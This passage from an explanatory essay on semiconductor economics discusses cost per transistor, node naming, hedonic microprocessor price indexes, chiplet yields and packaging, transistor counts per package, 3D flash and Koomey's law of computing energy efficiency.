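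Whether transistors became more expensive therefore depends almost entirely on the price of the 3 nm wafer. Jones works for TechInsights, which estimates wafer prices from TSMC's accounts, and puts the 3 nm price for large orders thousands of dollars below $20,000. If that price was $17,000, for example, any 2 nm price above about $19,600 made transistors more expensive. Jones also expected big customers to pay less than $30,000 for 2 nm. Even the most favourable combination of reported prices gives a fall in cost per transistor of only 3 or 4%, whereas a new node once brought a fall of 50%. The evidence that rapid cost declines have ended is therefore much stronger than the evidence that costs have risen.

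Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, does find an increase. In the analyst's model, a billion transistors cost about $5.40 to make at TSMC's 5 nm node and about $11 at A16, the node after 2 nm. The model covers very large AI chips and includes the cost of the many dies lost to defects, so its figures don't apply to small phone chips. Bajarin is more confident in the upward trend than in the $11 estimate, which is the middle of a range from the high single digits to the low teens.

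Bajarin adds that buyers of AI chips now care less about cost per transistor than about the output they get per watt or per dollar of equipment. These measures make sense for buyers, but they combine the benefits of smaller transistors with those of better design, memory and software, so they can keep improving after shrinking transistors is no longer worth the cost.

Foundry prices are also becoming a worse guide to manufacturing cost, because demand for AI chips exceeds supply. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, reports that TSMC plans to raise its baseline prices on advanced nodes by 5 to 10% in 2027 and to charge a further premium to customers who want extra capacity for high-performance chips. A customer ordering the same chip would then pay 5 to 10% more per transistor. The increase reflects both higher costs and TSMC's ability to charge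 more during a shortage.

### How node names lost their meaning

In the 1980s engineers named nodes after generations of memory chip. In the early 1990s, according to Mack, they switched to names based on the size of a transistor's features. The names no longer match those sizes. EEJournal points out that hardly any important structure measures 7 nm in TSMC's 7 nm process or 10 nm in Intel's 10 nm process. Manufacturers give each new node the next name everyone expects and then make the process as good as they can.

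The useful dimensions are pitches, the distances from one feature to the next of the same kind. Holt gives a pitch of 42 nm for the fins in Intel's 14 nm process, which are the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors. At TSMC's 3 nm node, the gate pitch is about 48 nm and the smallest pitch of the metal wires is about 23 nm. Gate pitch largely sets the width of a logic circuit and metal pitch largely sets its height, so together they are a good indicator of density.

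If "3 nm" and "2 nm" were real dimensions, moving from one to the other would raise density by a factor of (3/2)², or 2.25. TSMC reports a factor of 1.15. Jones notes that TSMC's technical paper on the 2 nm node gave no pitches, so outsiders could not check the figure against the geometry. A chart of node names over time will always show steady shrinking, because the companies choose the names. The latest labels, such as TSMC's A16 and Intel's 18A, continue the sequence in ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre.

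Several engineers have proposed labels based on density instead. In 2017 Intel's Mark Bohr suggested a weighted average for two standard circuits, a simple logic gate (NAND) and a more complex circuit that stores one bit (a flip-flop):

density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors / NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors / flip-flop area)

The result is in transistors per square millimetre, which anyone can compare across companies. But it is a theoretical density, the kind Flamm criticizes. Memory gives an idea of how far theoretical and actual density can differ. At TSMC's 7 nm node, one memory cell occupies 0.027 square micrometres, so a square millimetre packed with cells would hold 37 million bits. According to Jones, TSMC's actual memory arrays hold 25 million, because supporting circuits take up about a third of the area. That share varies from node to node, so the theoretical figure can misstate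 the trend as well as the level.

In 2020 H.-S. Philip Wong of Stanford University and colleagues proposed a label with three numbers: the density of logic transistors, the density of main memory and the density of connections between the two. Three numbers would be harder to game than one, but also harder to advertise. Chipmakers still use the nanometre names.

### The official price of microprocessors

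People buy processors rather than individual transistors, so economists measure how fast the price of a given amount of computing falls. The official US measure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' producer price index (PPI), showed microprocessor prices falling 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argue that most of this slowdown was a measurement error.

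The index appears to have used the matched-model method, which compares each product's price with its price in the previous period. This works well if sellers cut the prices of old chips when better ones appear. Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor it launched in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch, but did so for only about 20% of those it launched from 2010 to 2012.

Suppose a processor's list price stays at $200 for two years, and in the second year Intel launches one twice as fast at the same price. A matched-model index compares the old chip's price only with its own earlier price, so it shows no change, even though $200 now buys twice the performance.

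Nobody outside Intel knows why the list prices stopped changing. Intel may have given large customers growing discounts on older chips without changing the list. Or it may have charged the list prices, in which case few people would have bought those chips. Either way, the list price of an ageing chip was a poor guide to what most buyers were paying for performance.

### Adjusting prices for performance

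Byrne and colleagues instead built a hedonic index, which uses a statistical regression to separate price changes from quality changes.

1. They collected Intel's list prices for desktop processors and kept only those from each chip's first four quarters on sale, before the list price had time to go stale.
2. They matched each chip with its score on the SPEC benchmarks, as a measure of the performance that users get.
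3. For each pair of neighbouring years, they fitted the equation ln P = a + b ln S + d D + e. Here P is the price, S is the SPEC score, and D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The coefficient b captures how much more a faster chip costs, and e is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.
4. The coefficient d then gives the change in price between the two years for a chip of the same performance. As a percentage it is e^d − 1, where this e is the base of natural logarithms, and they applied a small statistical correction.
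5. They chained the yearly changes into one index.

For 2010 and 2011, for example, d was −1.027. Since e^(−1.027) is 0.36, the price of a given level of performance fell by about 64% between those two years. Two years later the fall was only 22%. The table gives average yearly changes for the official index and three hedonic indexes.

| Index | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index (PPI) | −48% | −26% | −6% |
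| Adjusted for performance, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Adjusted for performance, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Adjusted for technical features, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

Over the four years to 2013, the price would fall by 22% in total at a rate of 6% a year, and by 89% at a rate of 42% a year.

The last row of the table matters most for the dispute that followed. It comes from the same kind of regression, but with technical features such as clock speed, number of cores and memory in place of the SPEC score, and it shows a slowdown much like the official index's. Byrne and colleagues think this is because the estimate of quality depended mostly on clock speed, which had stopped rising even though chips kept getting faster in other ways. They argue that believing the last row means accepting either that processors hardly improved after 2004 or that buyers didn't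 care about the improvements.

A rough check without any regression supports them. The average list price of newly launched chips fell 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, and throughput rose 29% a year from 2004. Dividing 0.89 by 1.29 gives 0.69, so the price of performance fell about 31% a year. However, that price average covers only chips with SPEC scores, whose launch price fell much more than that of other chips. It dropped from $511 in 2000–04 to $210 in 2010–13, while the price of the others fell from $198 to $170.

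### Flamm's objection

Flamm built a separate hedonic index from Intel's list prices and found that price declines had slowed markedly. The index fell only about 3.5% a year from late 2010 to 2014, even less than the official index. Flamm concludes that the steady 42% decline is probably an artefact of leaving variables out of the regression.

Flamm argues that a chip's price depends on the cost of making it as well as on demand for it. Features such as extra cores, built-in graphics or low power consumption affect that cost. If a regression includes only performance, the effect of these features can end up in the coefficient meant to measure change over time. Flamm simulated ten million chips whose true price, at constant quality, fell by $10, and a regression on speed alone estimated a fall of $75. The size of that error depends on invented numbers, but the simulation shows that the problem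 is possible. Real data offer some support too, since technical features explained just over 70% of the variation in prices in Byrne and colleagues' regressions, while performance explained only about 45%.

Flamm also cites work by Sawyer and So, who added technical features to the performance regression and got a much slower decline after 2009. Byrne and colleagues had tried a similar combination and found the results hard to interpret, because the features largely determine performance and their effects are hard to separate in a regression.

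The retail prices Flamm collected up to 2010 followed roughly the same pattern as the list prices. That counts against the theory of hidden discounts, but only for small buyers. Large computer makers had their own terms, and Byrne and colleagues cite a report that Intel paid Dell $4.3 billion in rebates between 2003 and 2007.

Flamm's index has its own weakness. It compares price lists about a month apart and gives each family of chip designs a separate price level. When a new family offers more performance for the same money, the regression can attribute the improvement to that family's price level instead of counting it as a fall in price. The index then relies heavily on price changes within existing families, whose prices had stopped changing. This would help explain why the index usually stays close to Flamm's matched-model index.

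The case for replacing the old method is strong because its failure follows directly from how Intel set its list prices. The evidence for the 42% figure is weaker, and the true decline may be well below it. Byrne and colleagues also chose their measure after seeing the official index flatten, but they identified a specific fault in that index. Before 2004, when the fault was absent, their index agreed fairly well with the official one.

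Their data end in 2013, before Intel's 14 nm chips reached the market, so a rapid fall in processor prices up to then is compatible with a later plateau in cost per transistor. Memory chips give a simpler test for the following years because a bit of memory needs little adjustment for quality. In the Bank of Korea's export index, which Flamm uses, the dollar price of DRAM fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose about 2% a year until 2016. Three companies made most of the world's DRAM by then, so weaker competition may explain part of the change.

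## Chiplets, stacked chips and counting transistors per package

When transistors stop getting much smaller or cheaper, designers can still fit more of them into a product by using more silicon. Chipmakers now do this by combining several dies in one package, the housing that connects silicon to a circuit board. Engineers call small dies made for this purpose chiplets. As a result, companies discussing Moore's law increasingly count the transistors in a package, a number that can rise even if the transistors don't improve.

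### Why makers split large dies

A lithography machine prints a chip's pattern one rectangle at a time. The largest rectangle it can expose, the reticle limit, measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 mm². To make a larger circuit, a manufacturer has to stitch several exposures together or divide the design among several chips.

Yield gives makers a reason to split even a die that fits. If fatal defects land at random with an average density D, a die of area A escapes them all with probability

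Y = e^(−DA)

Suppose there are 0.1 defects per square centimetre. An 8 cm² die, which is close to the limit, has a probability of e^(−0.8), or 45%, of working. For a 2 cm² die, the probability is e^(−0.2), or 82%. On average, the maker has to process 17.8 cm² of silicon for each working large die (8/0.45), but only 9.8 cm² for four working small ones (8/0.82).

This saving depends on testing the small dies before assembly. The probability that four untested dies all work is 0.82⁴, or 45% again, because the total area is the same. Splitting helps because when testing finds a defect, the maker discards only one 2 cm² die instead of 8 cm² of silicon.

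Real defects tend to cluster, so cost models often use a different formula, Y = (1 + DA/α)^(−α), in which a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 3, the large die's yield rises to 49% and the small die's barely changes. Clustering slightly improves the yield of large dies because several defects often fall on the same die.

### What the simple sum leaves out

Chiplets need extra circuits to communicate with each other. *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022), a cost model for such designs, assumes that these circuits take up 10% of each chiplet. Some packages also fail during assembly. TSMC reported yields above 98% for its largest mass-produced packages, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026), so a 2% loss is realistic.

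| Design | Silicon processed per working product |
|---|---|
| One 8 cm² die | 17.8 cm² |
| Four 2 cm² dies | 9.8 cm² |
| Four dies, each 10% larger for links | 11.0 cm² |
| The same, with 2% lost in assembly | 11.2 cm² |

The saving shrinks from 45% to 37%. Tests also miss some bad dies. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), another cost model, includes a term for the share of faults that a test detects. If a test catches 95% of the faulty 2 cm² dies, about 1% of those that pass are still bad. A package of four then has a 4% chance of containing a bad die, and a package of sixteen has a 16% chance. One missed fault can waste all the good dies in the package, along with some expensive memory.

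Feng and Ma applied their model to AMD's 7 nm processors and found that chiplets saved up to half the cost of the dies, but packaging made up 30% of the total cost of a 16-core product. Splitting a die saves the most on advanced nodes, where defects add more to the cost. At 5 nm, they account for more than half the cost of making an 800 mm² die. On the older 14 nm node, yields are better and packaging cancels much of the saving. Each type of chiplet also needs its own design work and masks. In one of Feng and Ma's examples, a 5 nm product split in two became cheaper than a single die only at around two million units. A company can reach that volume sooner by using the same chiplet in several products.

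The best size for a chiplet depends on all these costs. For an 800 mm² processor, Graening and colleagues found that nine chiplets of 88 mm² were cheapest at 3 nm, and four of 200 mm² at 40 nm. They assumed more defects than the calculation above, which favours smaller dies.

None of these sums includes electricity or cooling. Sending a bit to another die takes more energy than sending it across the same die, though much less than sending it to another package. A package with twice as many dies gives off roughly twice the heat if each die runs as before. AMD's MI355X, an AI processor, uses up to 1,400 watts. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) estimates that its successor uses more than 2,000 watts, although AMD has not published a figure.

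Stacking makes cooling harder. In 1965 Moore argued that integrated circuits would not overheat because they are flat, so every source of heat is close to a cooling surface. When one die sits on another, heat from the lower die must pass through the upper one, and both share the same cooling surface. Stacking two identical processor dies would double the heat per square millimetre, which Dennard scaling once kept roughly constant. Intel (2024) said that transistors running below 0.3 volts would help with "increasing thermal bottlenecks", but researchers still have to develop them.

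### Ways of joining dies

Dies are easiest to cool when they sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Tiny solder bumps connect the dies to the interposer, which sits on the base of the package. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". Because an interposer is a large piece of silicon, it can have defects and adds to the cost. Intel's alternative, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges in the base of the package only where neighbouring dies need to connect.

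A second method bonds dies on top of each other. In hybrid bonding, the metal pads and the insulating surfaces around them join directly, without solder, so the connections can be much closer together. The surfaces must be extremely clean because silicon is rigid, and a single small particle can hold a large area apart.

Makers also stack memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM dies piled up and connected by vertical wires through the silicon. The stacks sit next to the processor in the same package. Nvidia says that each stack in Rubin, its newest AI processor, is 12 dies high and that the package holds up to 288 gigabytes of memory.

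The pitch p of the connections determines how many fit in a given area. A square grid has 1/p² connections per unit area, so halving the pitch allows four times as many.

| Connection | Pitch | Connections per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Fine solder bumps | 25 µm | 1,600 |
| TSMC hybrid bonding, 2025 | 6 µm | 28,000 |
| TSMC hybrid bonding, planned for 2029 | 4.5 µm | 49,000 |
| Intel research, 2022 | 3 µm | 111,000 |
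| Approximate finest pitch in the UCIe-3D standard | 1 µm | 1,000,000 |

UCIe is an industry standard for making chiplets from different companies work together. Intel (2022) said that a 3 µm pitch gives connections about as dense as those in a single-die system, and called the result "quasi-monolithic". The term fits the links between large blocks of circuitry, but the finest wires on TSMC's 3 nm chips are 23 nm apart, about 130 times closer. Designers can therefore split a processor between blocks much more easily than within one.

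### The same products counted in three ways

Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two dies, each close to the reticle limit. A fast link lets the two dies work as one processor. AMD lists 320 billion transistors for the MI455X, which it launched in July 2026. According to Jon Peddie Research, that package contains eight compute dies made at 2 nm and two base dies made at 3 nm. Four compute dies sit on each base die, so the compute dies are closer to the cooler.

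Nvidia's last three generations are a good test because the company moved from one die per package to two. Silicon Wire's *NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026) gives the earlier counts as 80 billion transistors for the H100 and 208 billion for Blackwell. The dies in all three generations are near the size limit, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts Rubin's at around 800 mm² each. The last column uses that area for every die.

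| Processor | Dies | Transistors per package | Per die | Per mm² of silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1 | 80 billion | 80 billion | 100 million |
| Blackwell (2024) | 2 | 208 billion | 104 billion | 130 million |
| Rubin (2026) | 2 | 336 billion | 168 billion | 210 million |

The doubling times are very different:

| Unit | 2022–24 | 2024–26 | 2022–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | 1.5 years | 2.9 years | 1.9 years |
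| Die, or mm² of silicon | 5.3 years | 2.9 years | 3.7 years |

Over the four years, the count per package doubled slightly faster than every two years, a pace that would suggest Moore's law still holds. The other two measures took almost twice as long to double. The whole difference comes from Blackwell's second die, which doubled the count per package. From Blackwell to Rubin the number of dies stayed the same, so all three measures grew at the same rate. That rate is close to the three-year doubling that Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, described in 2023, according to TechRadar's *Where we stand after 60 years of Moore’s Law*.

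The next jump could also come from putting more dies in a package. In 2025 Nvidia announced plans to release Rubin Ultra, with four large dies per package, in the second half of 2027. If each die has as many transistors as a Rubin die, the package will hold 672 billion. That would double Rubin's total in about a year with no gain in density.

Counting transistors per die can also mislead. AMD's MI455X averages 32 billion transistors per die, about a fifth of Rubin's figure, because AMD chose smaller dies, not because its manufacturing is five times worse. Transistors per die was a reasonable measure of progress while makers had good reason to build the largest die they could afford, but chiplets have removed that reason.

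Transistors per square millimetre of silicon is the best of the three for judging manufacturing progress, if the area includes every layer of a stack. If it includes only the footprint, stacking one die on another doubles the measured density without making the transistors smaller. AMD's MI455X has 72% more transistors than the MI355X. Although ServeTheHome attributes much of the increase to the 2 nm node, the MI355X already used 3 nm compute dies, and TSMC reports a density gain of only about 15% from 3 nm to 2 nm. Most of the increase must therefore come from using more silicon or from putting the base dies on a newer node.

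The press and even manufacturers use these units inconsistently. ServeTheHome called the MI455X package a "chip" until a reader objected that every die inside is a chip, and the site agreed that "package" was clearer. Nvidia names its server racks by the number of processors they contain. In 2025 it said it would start counting dies instead of packages, which changed the number from 72 to 144 for the same hardware, as Glenn Lockwood records in online notes on the company's systems. In January 2026 Nvidia was using 72 again.

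### A trillion transistors

Intel publicly adopted the package as its unit. In August 2022 Gelsinger spoke of going from 100 billion transistors on a package to a trillion by 2030, and that December the company presented the trillion-transistor goal as keeping Moore's law on track. Two years later it described the industry as heading for a trillion "on a chip" by 2030. The number and date were the same, but a reader of the later statement would not know that the goal referred to packages.

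A tenfold increase in eight years means a doubling every 2.4 years, which is slower than the traditional two-year pace even when transistors are counted per package. The forecast has been accurate so far. Steady exponential growth from 100 billion transistors in 2022 to a trillion in 2030 would reach 316 billion in 2026, almost exactly what Nvidia and AMD have reached.

They may well beat it from here, because packages are growing quickly. TSMC (2026) already makes CoWoS packages with room for 5.5 reticles' worth of silicon and plans to produce 14-reticle versions in 2028, each holding about ten large compute dies and 20 memory stacks. Ten dies like Rubin's would have 1.7 trillion transistors. TSMC's earlier plans stopped at 9.5 reticles, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026). For 2029 TSMC plans a 40-reticle system, which would cover nearly half of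 a 300 mm wafer. Intel expects its EMIB packages to exceed 12 reticles by 2028.

From 2026 to 2028, TSMC's largest package would grow at a rate equal to doubling every 18 months. TSMC's transistors will improve much more slowly. A chip design takes up 6% less area on the A13 node, due in 2029, than on A14, due a year earlier. A13 is a minor update rather than a full generation, but full generations now come only about every three years.

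Whether a package has already reached a trillion transistors depends on whether memory counts. Each bit of DRAM uses one transistor, so the MI455X's 432 gigabytes of memory contain about 3.5 trillion, which AMD leaves out of its figure of 320 billion. Nvidia seems to have counted memory in the six trillion transistors it gave for a larger unit, the Vera Rubin board. PC Gamer pointed out that six trillion would take 30 of the largest possible processor dies. The board's two Rubin processors and its central processor, which has 227 billion transistors according to Wccftech, total only 0.9 trillion. The memory in the two Rubin packages adds between 4.6 and 5 trillion, which brings the total close to six. A full rack has 36 such boards, or 216 trillion transistors at six trillion each, close to the 220 trillion that SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026) reports.

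A package with a trillion transistors is already on sale if the count includes memory, but is a few years off if it doesn't. Adding a package count that includes memory to an older series of processor die counts could raise the trend by more than three doublings in one step.

### Moore's remark about smaller functions

People who regard chiplets as a continuation of Moore's law often cite Moore himself. Near the end of his 1965 paper, under the heading "Day of Reckoning", he wrote that it "may prove to be more economical to build large systems out of smaller functions", separately packaged and interconnected. *An Open Chiplet Ecosystem for Constructing System-in-Package with Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express*, a 2024 conference paper by the Intel engineers Das Sharma and Liu, quotes the sentence and adds, "That day is already here!" Data Center Dynamics' *Making connections* (2025) treats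 the sentence as a description of chiplets.

EEJournal's *Happy Birthday to Gordon Moore* disagrees, and Moore's wording supports it. He wrote of functions that are "separately packaged", whereas chiplets share a package. In 1965 the phrase meant individual chips in their own housings, wired together on a circuit board, and engineers were already building systems that way.

Moore's reasoning applies to chiplets better than the sentence itself does. The passage is about minimizing the total cost of a system, including engineering, and he suggested spreading design costs over several identical items. Companies do this when they reuse one chiplet across a range of products.

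Moore's 1975 analysis offers a stronger argument for continuity, though supporters rarely mention it. He attributed 4.3 of the 16 doublings since 1959 to larger dies, so using more silicon was part of the trend from the start. From the H100 to Rubin, the transistor count per package doubled 2.1 times. One doubling came from adding a second die and the rest from denser silicon. Extra area's share of the doublings has thus risen from about a quarter to about half.

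But in Moore's day, dies grew because engineers kept reducing the density of defects, which made large working dies cheaper. A second Rubin die costs about as much to make as the first. Splitting a low-yield die into smaller ones does save money, as the calculation above shows, but Nvidia went from one full-sized die to two, which brought no such saving.

The history of multichip packages also complicates any continuous trend line. EEJournal's writer was covering them in 1988, when they were already an established technique, but the usual charts of Moore's law plot single dies for that period. A consistent package series would have to include those multichip packages, which would raise the early points and flatten the slope. Using dies for the old points and packages for the new ones redefines the metric partway through the series.

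The package is still the more useful unit for many buyers. Someone running a large AI model wants computing power and memory close together, and cares little about how many pieces of silicon provide them. The work also divides well across dies, so the extra transistors get used. The transistor count per package is a sound guide to the size of the processor one can buy, but a poor guide to whether computing is getting cheaper, which is the benefit people had learned to expect from Moore's law.

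### Why stacking made flash memory cheaper

Stacking can lower costs under the right conditions, as it did for flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives. Flash makers spent decades shrinking memory cells laid out in a single layer, until interference between neighbouring cells and poor reliability stopped them at around 15 nm. In 2013 they began selling chips with cells in 24 layers.

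They did not build one flat memory on top of another. As imec, a Belgian chip research institute, explains, that would have required too many processing steps. The usual method forms all the layers together:

1. The maker deposits a tall stack of thin films, alternating between an insulating oxide and a temporary nitride.
2. An etching machine drills narrow holes through the entire stack at once.
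3. The maker lines each hole with materials that trap electric charge and adds a thin channel of silicon to carry current.
4. Metal replaces the nitride. Each place where a metal layer surrounds a hole is now a memory cell.

One round of hole-drilling serves every layer. Let F be the cost of the steps that the maker performs once per stack, v the cost of each added layer, b the number of bits in a layer, and n the number of layers. The cost per bit is

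(F + nv) / (nb)

With more layers, the fixed cost F is spread over more bits. If F is 100 times v, for example, going from 24 layers to 96 cuts the cost per bit by 60%. SemiAnalysis put the actual decline after the introduction of 3D flash at around 21% a year, or a halving about every three years.

Stacking logic dies does not in itself make transistors cheaper, because each die goes through the full manufacturing process, including all its expensive lithography, before bonding. If a die costs c and has N transistors, a stack of two costs at least 2c for 2N transistors, plus the cost of bonding and losses, so the cost per transistor stays the same or rises slightly. Designers stack logic dies to shorten connections and save space, and they can save money by making less demanding circuits on an older node. Kurzweil forecast that three-dimensional computing would follow the flat chip, but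 continuing the fall in costs would take more than bonding dies together.

Flash is a case of paradigm stitching, because the measure buyers cared about, cost per bit, kept the same unit across two technologies. Adding layers is only a means of lowering that cost, and growth in the number of layers has already slowed. Layers rose from 24 in 2014 to 238 in 2022, according to Blocks & Files' *Kioxia plots tech route to 1,000 layer 3D NAND by 2027*, doubling every 2.4 years. Kioxia, a Japanese flash maker, extrapolated that trend to 1,000 layers in 2027, which implies about 745 in 2026. SK Hynix plans to begin mass production of a 375-layer chip by the end of 2026, according to TechSpot. People inside the company have called it a "400-layer" product. At 375 layers, the doubling time since 2022 would be about six years.

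The formula accounts for part of the slowdown. With the same illustrative costs, going from 300 layers to 1,000 lowers the cost per bit by less than 18%, because F is already spread over many layers. The actual saving is probably smaller, since each added layer makes the holes deeper and harder to drill evenly. Every layer also needs an exposed edge for its electrical connection, and these edges form a staircase that takes up more of the chip as the stack grows.

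Makers have turned to other ways of raising density, such as smaller cells and more bits per cell. Kioxia's 332-layer design stores 59% more bits per square millimetre than its predecessor. Makers have also started building the stack in separately processed sections, which imec warned in 2022 would add many masks and steps. In its latest research, Kioxia goes further by bonding two wafers with 218 layers each, according to TrendForce. Each wafer needs its own holes, so bonding doubles both F and the number of bits, and the cost per bit behaves much as it does in stacked logic.

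Current flash prices can't show whether costs are still falling. Yole Group's *Technology, Process and Cost Comparison* reports that prices rose by around 280% in a year, to more than $0.24 per gigabyte, as AI companies bought up supply.

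## Koomey's law and the energy efficiency of computing

Koomey's law is the observation that the amount of computing a machine can do per unit of electricity has doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s. Jonathan Koomey, then a consulting professor at Stanford University, published it in 2011 with Stephen Berard of Microsoft, Marla Sanchez of Carnegie Mellon University and Henry Wong of Intel. The pace had already slowed about ten years earlier, but the paper did not identify the slowdown. Koomey later turned to a different measure, which was still improving at close to the old rate.

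### Sixty years of computers on one line

The 2011 paper, *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, uses one measure throughout:

computations per kWh = computations per hour at full load / kWh used per hour at full load

The series starts in 1946 with ENIAC, a vacuum-tube computer that calculated artillery tables for the US Army. MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) gives its power as 150 kilowatts and its speed as a few hundred calculations per second. At 300 per second, ENIAC would do 1.08 million calculations in an hour using 150 kWh, or about 7,200 calculations per kWh.

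Most of the computing speeds in *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time* (Koomey, 2010) came from Nordhaus's series, and Koomey used benchmarks to fit newer machines into it. The team accepted only power measurements of fully busy computers. Some came from published surveys of the 1950s and 1960s. The researchers took others themselves on old machines in Microsoft's archives, a national laboratory, a private collection and the basement of Koomey's in-laws. For portable computers, they subtracted the screen's power use.

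The energy efficiency of vacuum-tube computers doubled every 1.35 years, then rose sharply when transistors replaced tubes. Efficiency improved more slowly while makers built computers from individual transistors, according to the paper's abstract in Koomey's *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis* (2011). From 1975, the efficiency of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years.

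Efficiency rose along with speed because making parts smaller improves both. This held for both vacuum tubes and transistors, and Koomey told MIT Technology Review that the trend was "a fundamental characteristic of information technology that uses electrons for switching". The trend line is a fairly clean case of paradigm stitching because the unit and the load stay the same from one technology to the next.

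Koomey also thought efficiency was still far from its limit. In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman had estimated that computers could become 100 billion times as efficient before reaching a theoretical limit, and by 2011 they had improved only about 40,000-fold. But it is hard to predict from a distant limit how fast engineers will approach it. In a podcast covered by insideHPC's *Is There a Moore’s Law for Energy Efficiency?* (2012), Koomey said that contacts at Intel expected the trend to continue for at least ten more years, which would mean a hundredfold gain per decade.

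### The slowdown after 2000

Koomey later re-analyzed the data with Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at AMD. In a 2016 article in Electronic Design, they put the doubling time at 1.6 years up to about 2000 and 2.6 years afterwards. Koomey explains in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that the first paper had not examined the years after 2000 in detail, and that the slowdown showed up when the same data were re-analyzed. AMD's figures for 2008 to 2016 matched the slower rate almost exactly. In *Our analysis of the electricity intensity of networks was published last month*, Koomey (2017) attributes the slowdown to the end of the voltage cuts that had come with Dennard scaling.

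Over ten years the two rates give

2^(10/1.6) ≈ 76 and 2^(10/2.6) ≈ 14

After a decade at the slower pace, a computer needs about five times as much electricity for a given job as it would have under the old trend. Koomey and Naffziger rounded the doubling times to 1.5 and 2.5 years, which correspond to 100-fold and 16-fold gains in efficiency over a decade.

The original fit had an R², the share of the variation in the data that the fitted line accounts for, of 98.3%. But a straight line can have an R² that high even when the trend has broken. Suppose efficiency doubles every 1.6 years from 1950 to 2000 and every 2.6 years from 2000 to 2010, with no random scatter. The table compares the number of doublings since 1950 with the best-fitting straight line.

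| Year | Actual doublings | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 1960 | 6.25 | 6.42 |
| 1970 | 12.50 | 12.41 |
| 1980 | 18.75 | 18.41 |
| 1990 | 25.00 | 24.40 |
| 2000 | 31.25 | 30.39 |
| 2010 | 35.10 | 36.38 |

The squared gaps between the two columns sum to 3.1, and the squared distances of the actual values from their average sum to 1,009, so R² is 1 − 3.1/1,009, or 99.7%. The fitted line has a doubling time of 1.67 years, and by 2010 it overstates efficiency by a factor of 2.4.

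R² is high because the data span 35 doublings, so one decade of slower progress barely lowers it. Even if progress had stopped completely in 2000, R² would still be 97.7%. In the real data, scatter and other departures from the line left 1.7% of the variation unexplained, several times as much as the break produces in this example. A better check is to fit the two periods separately, or to look at the gaps between the actual values and the line. In the table, the actual values rise relative to the line in every decade up to 2000 and then drop well below it.

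### Typical-use efficiency

Koomey and Naffziger argued that efficiency at full load had become the wrong measure for most devices. They estimated from a standard battery-life test that most computers run at their peak only 1 to 2% of the time. For the rest of the time, the important measure is how much power the computer draws while idle.

Ideally, typical-use efficiency would be the number of computations a device performs in a year divided by the electricity it uses in that year. Nobody has an agreed profile of how people use their computers, so Koomey and Naffziger substituted a ratio of two indexes, each set to 1 in a base year:

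typical-use efficiency = index of maximum computing speed / index of average power over the year

If a laptop is active for a share u of the time, its average power is

u × P(active) + (1 − u) × P(idle)

As an illustration, take a laptop that draws 30 watts when active, which is 2% of the time, and keep its speed constant.

| Idle power | Average power | Gain in typical-use efficiency |
|---|---|---|
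| 5 W | 5.5 W | 1 |
| 1 W | 1.58 W | 3.5-fold |
| 0.1 W | 0.70 W | 7.9-fold |
| 0 W | 0.6 W | 9.2-fold |

Engineers can improve this laptop's score almost eightfold by cutting idle power, without making any computation more efficient. After that, further cuts to idle power would gain almost nothing. Koomey and Naffziger acknowledged this limit and expected the brief active periods to dominate laptops' energy use again during the following decade.

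The typical-use efficiency of AMD's notebook processors doubled every 1.7 years between 2008 and 2016. The SPECpower benchmark, which records servers' power use at different loads, allows a more direct comparison between typical-use and full-load efficiency. From 2009 to 2016, servers' full-load efficiency doubled every 2.9 years, while their typical-use efficiency doubled every 1.7. "Efficiency's brief reprieve" (Koomey 2015) projected that typical-use efficiency would double about every 1.5 years from 2008 to 2020, similar to the pace at full load before 2000. Part of that estimate was a forecast based on AMD's product plans.

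The timing of the change is suspicious, and so is AMD's involvement, because the company had set itself a public goal for typical-use efficiency in 2014 and it approached Koomey with the data. But there is a good case for changing the measure. Interest in Koomey's law came largely from batteries. In 2011 Koomey had said that, for a fixed amount of computing, the battery a device needs would halve every year and a half. Efficiency at full load could not support that claim for a laptop that is idle most of the time. Koomey and Naffziger also published the old measure next to the new one, so readers could see that improvement on the old measure had slowed.

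The speed index in the numerator is harder to defend. It assumes a laptop twice as fast does twice as much computing over the year. If a new laptop is twice as fast and draws the same average power, typical-use efficiency doubles, but someone who writes the same emails on it gets no extra battery life. For that person, average power alone would be the better measure.

Efficiency at full load is still the measure that matters for busy machines. Office servers often run at around 10% of capacity, the level Koomey and Naffziger used for typical use, and in 2011 Koomey called most data centre computers "terribly underutilized". But Koomey and Naffziger acknowledge in a note that Google, Microsoft and Amazon kept their servers much busier, and that efficiency there was growing at about the full-load rate. Full-load efficiency also matters most for supercomputers and AI accelerators (the chips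 that train and run AI models), which are too expensive to leave idle for long.

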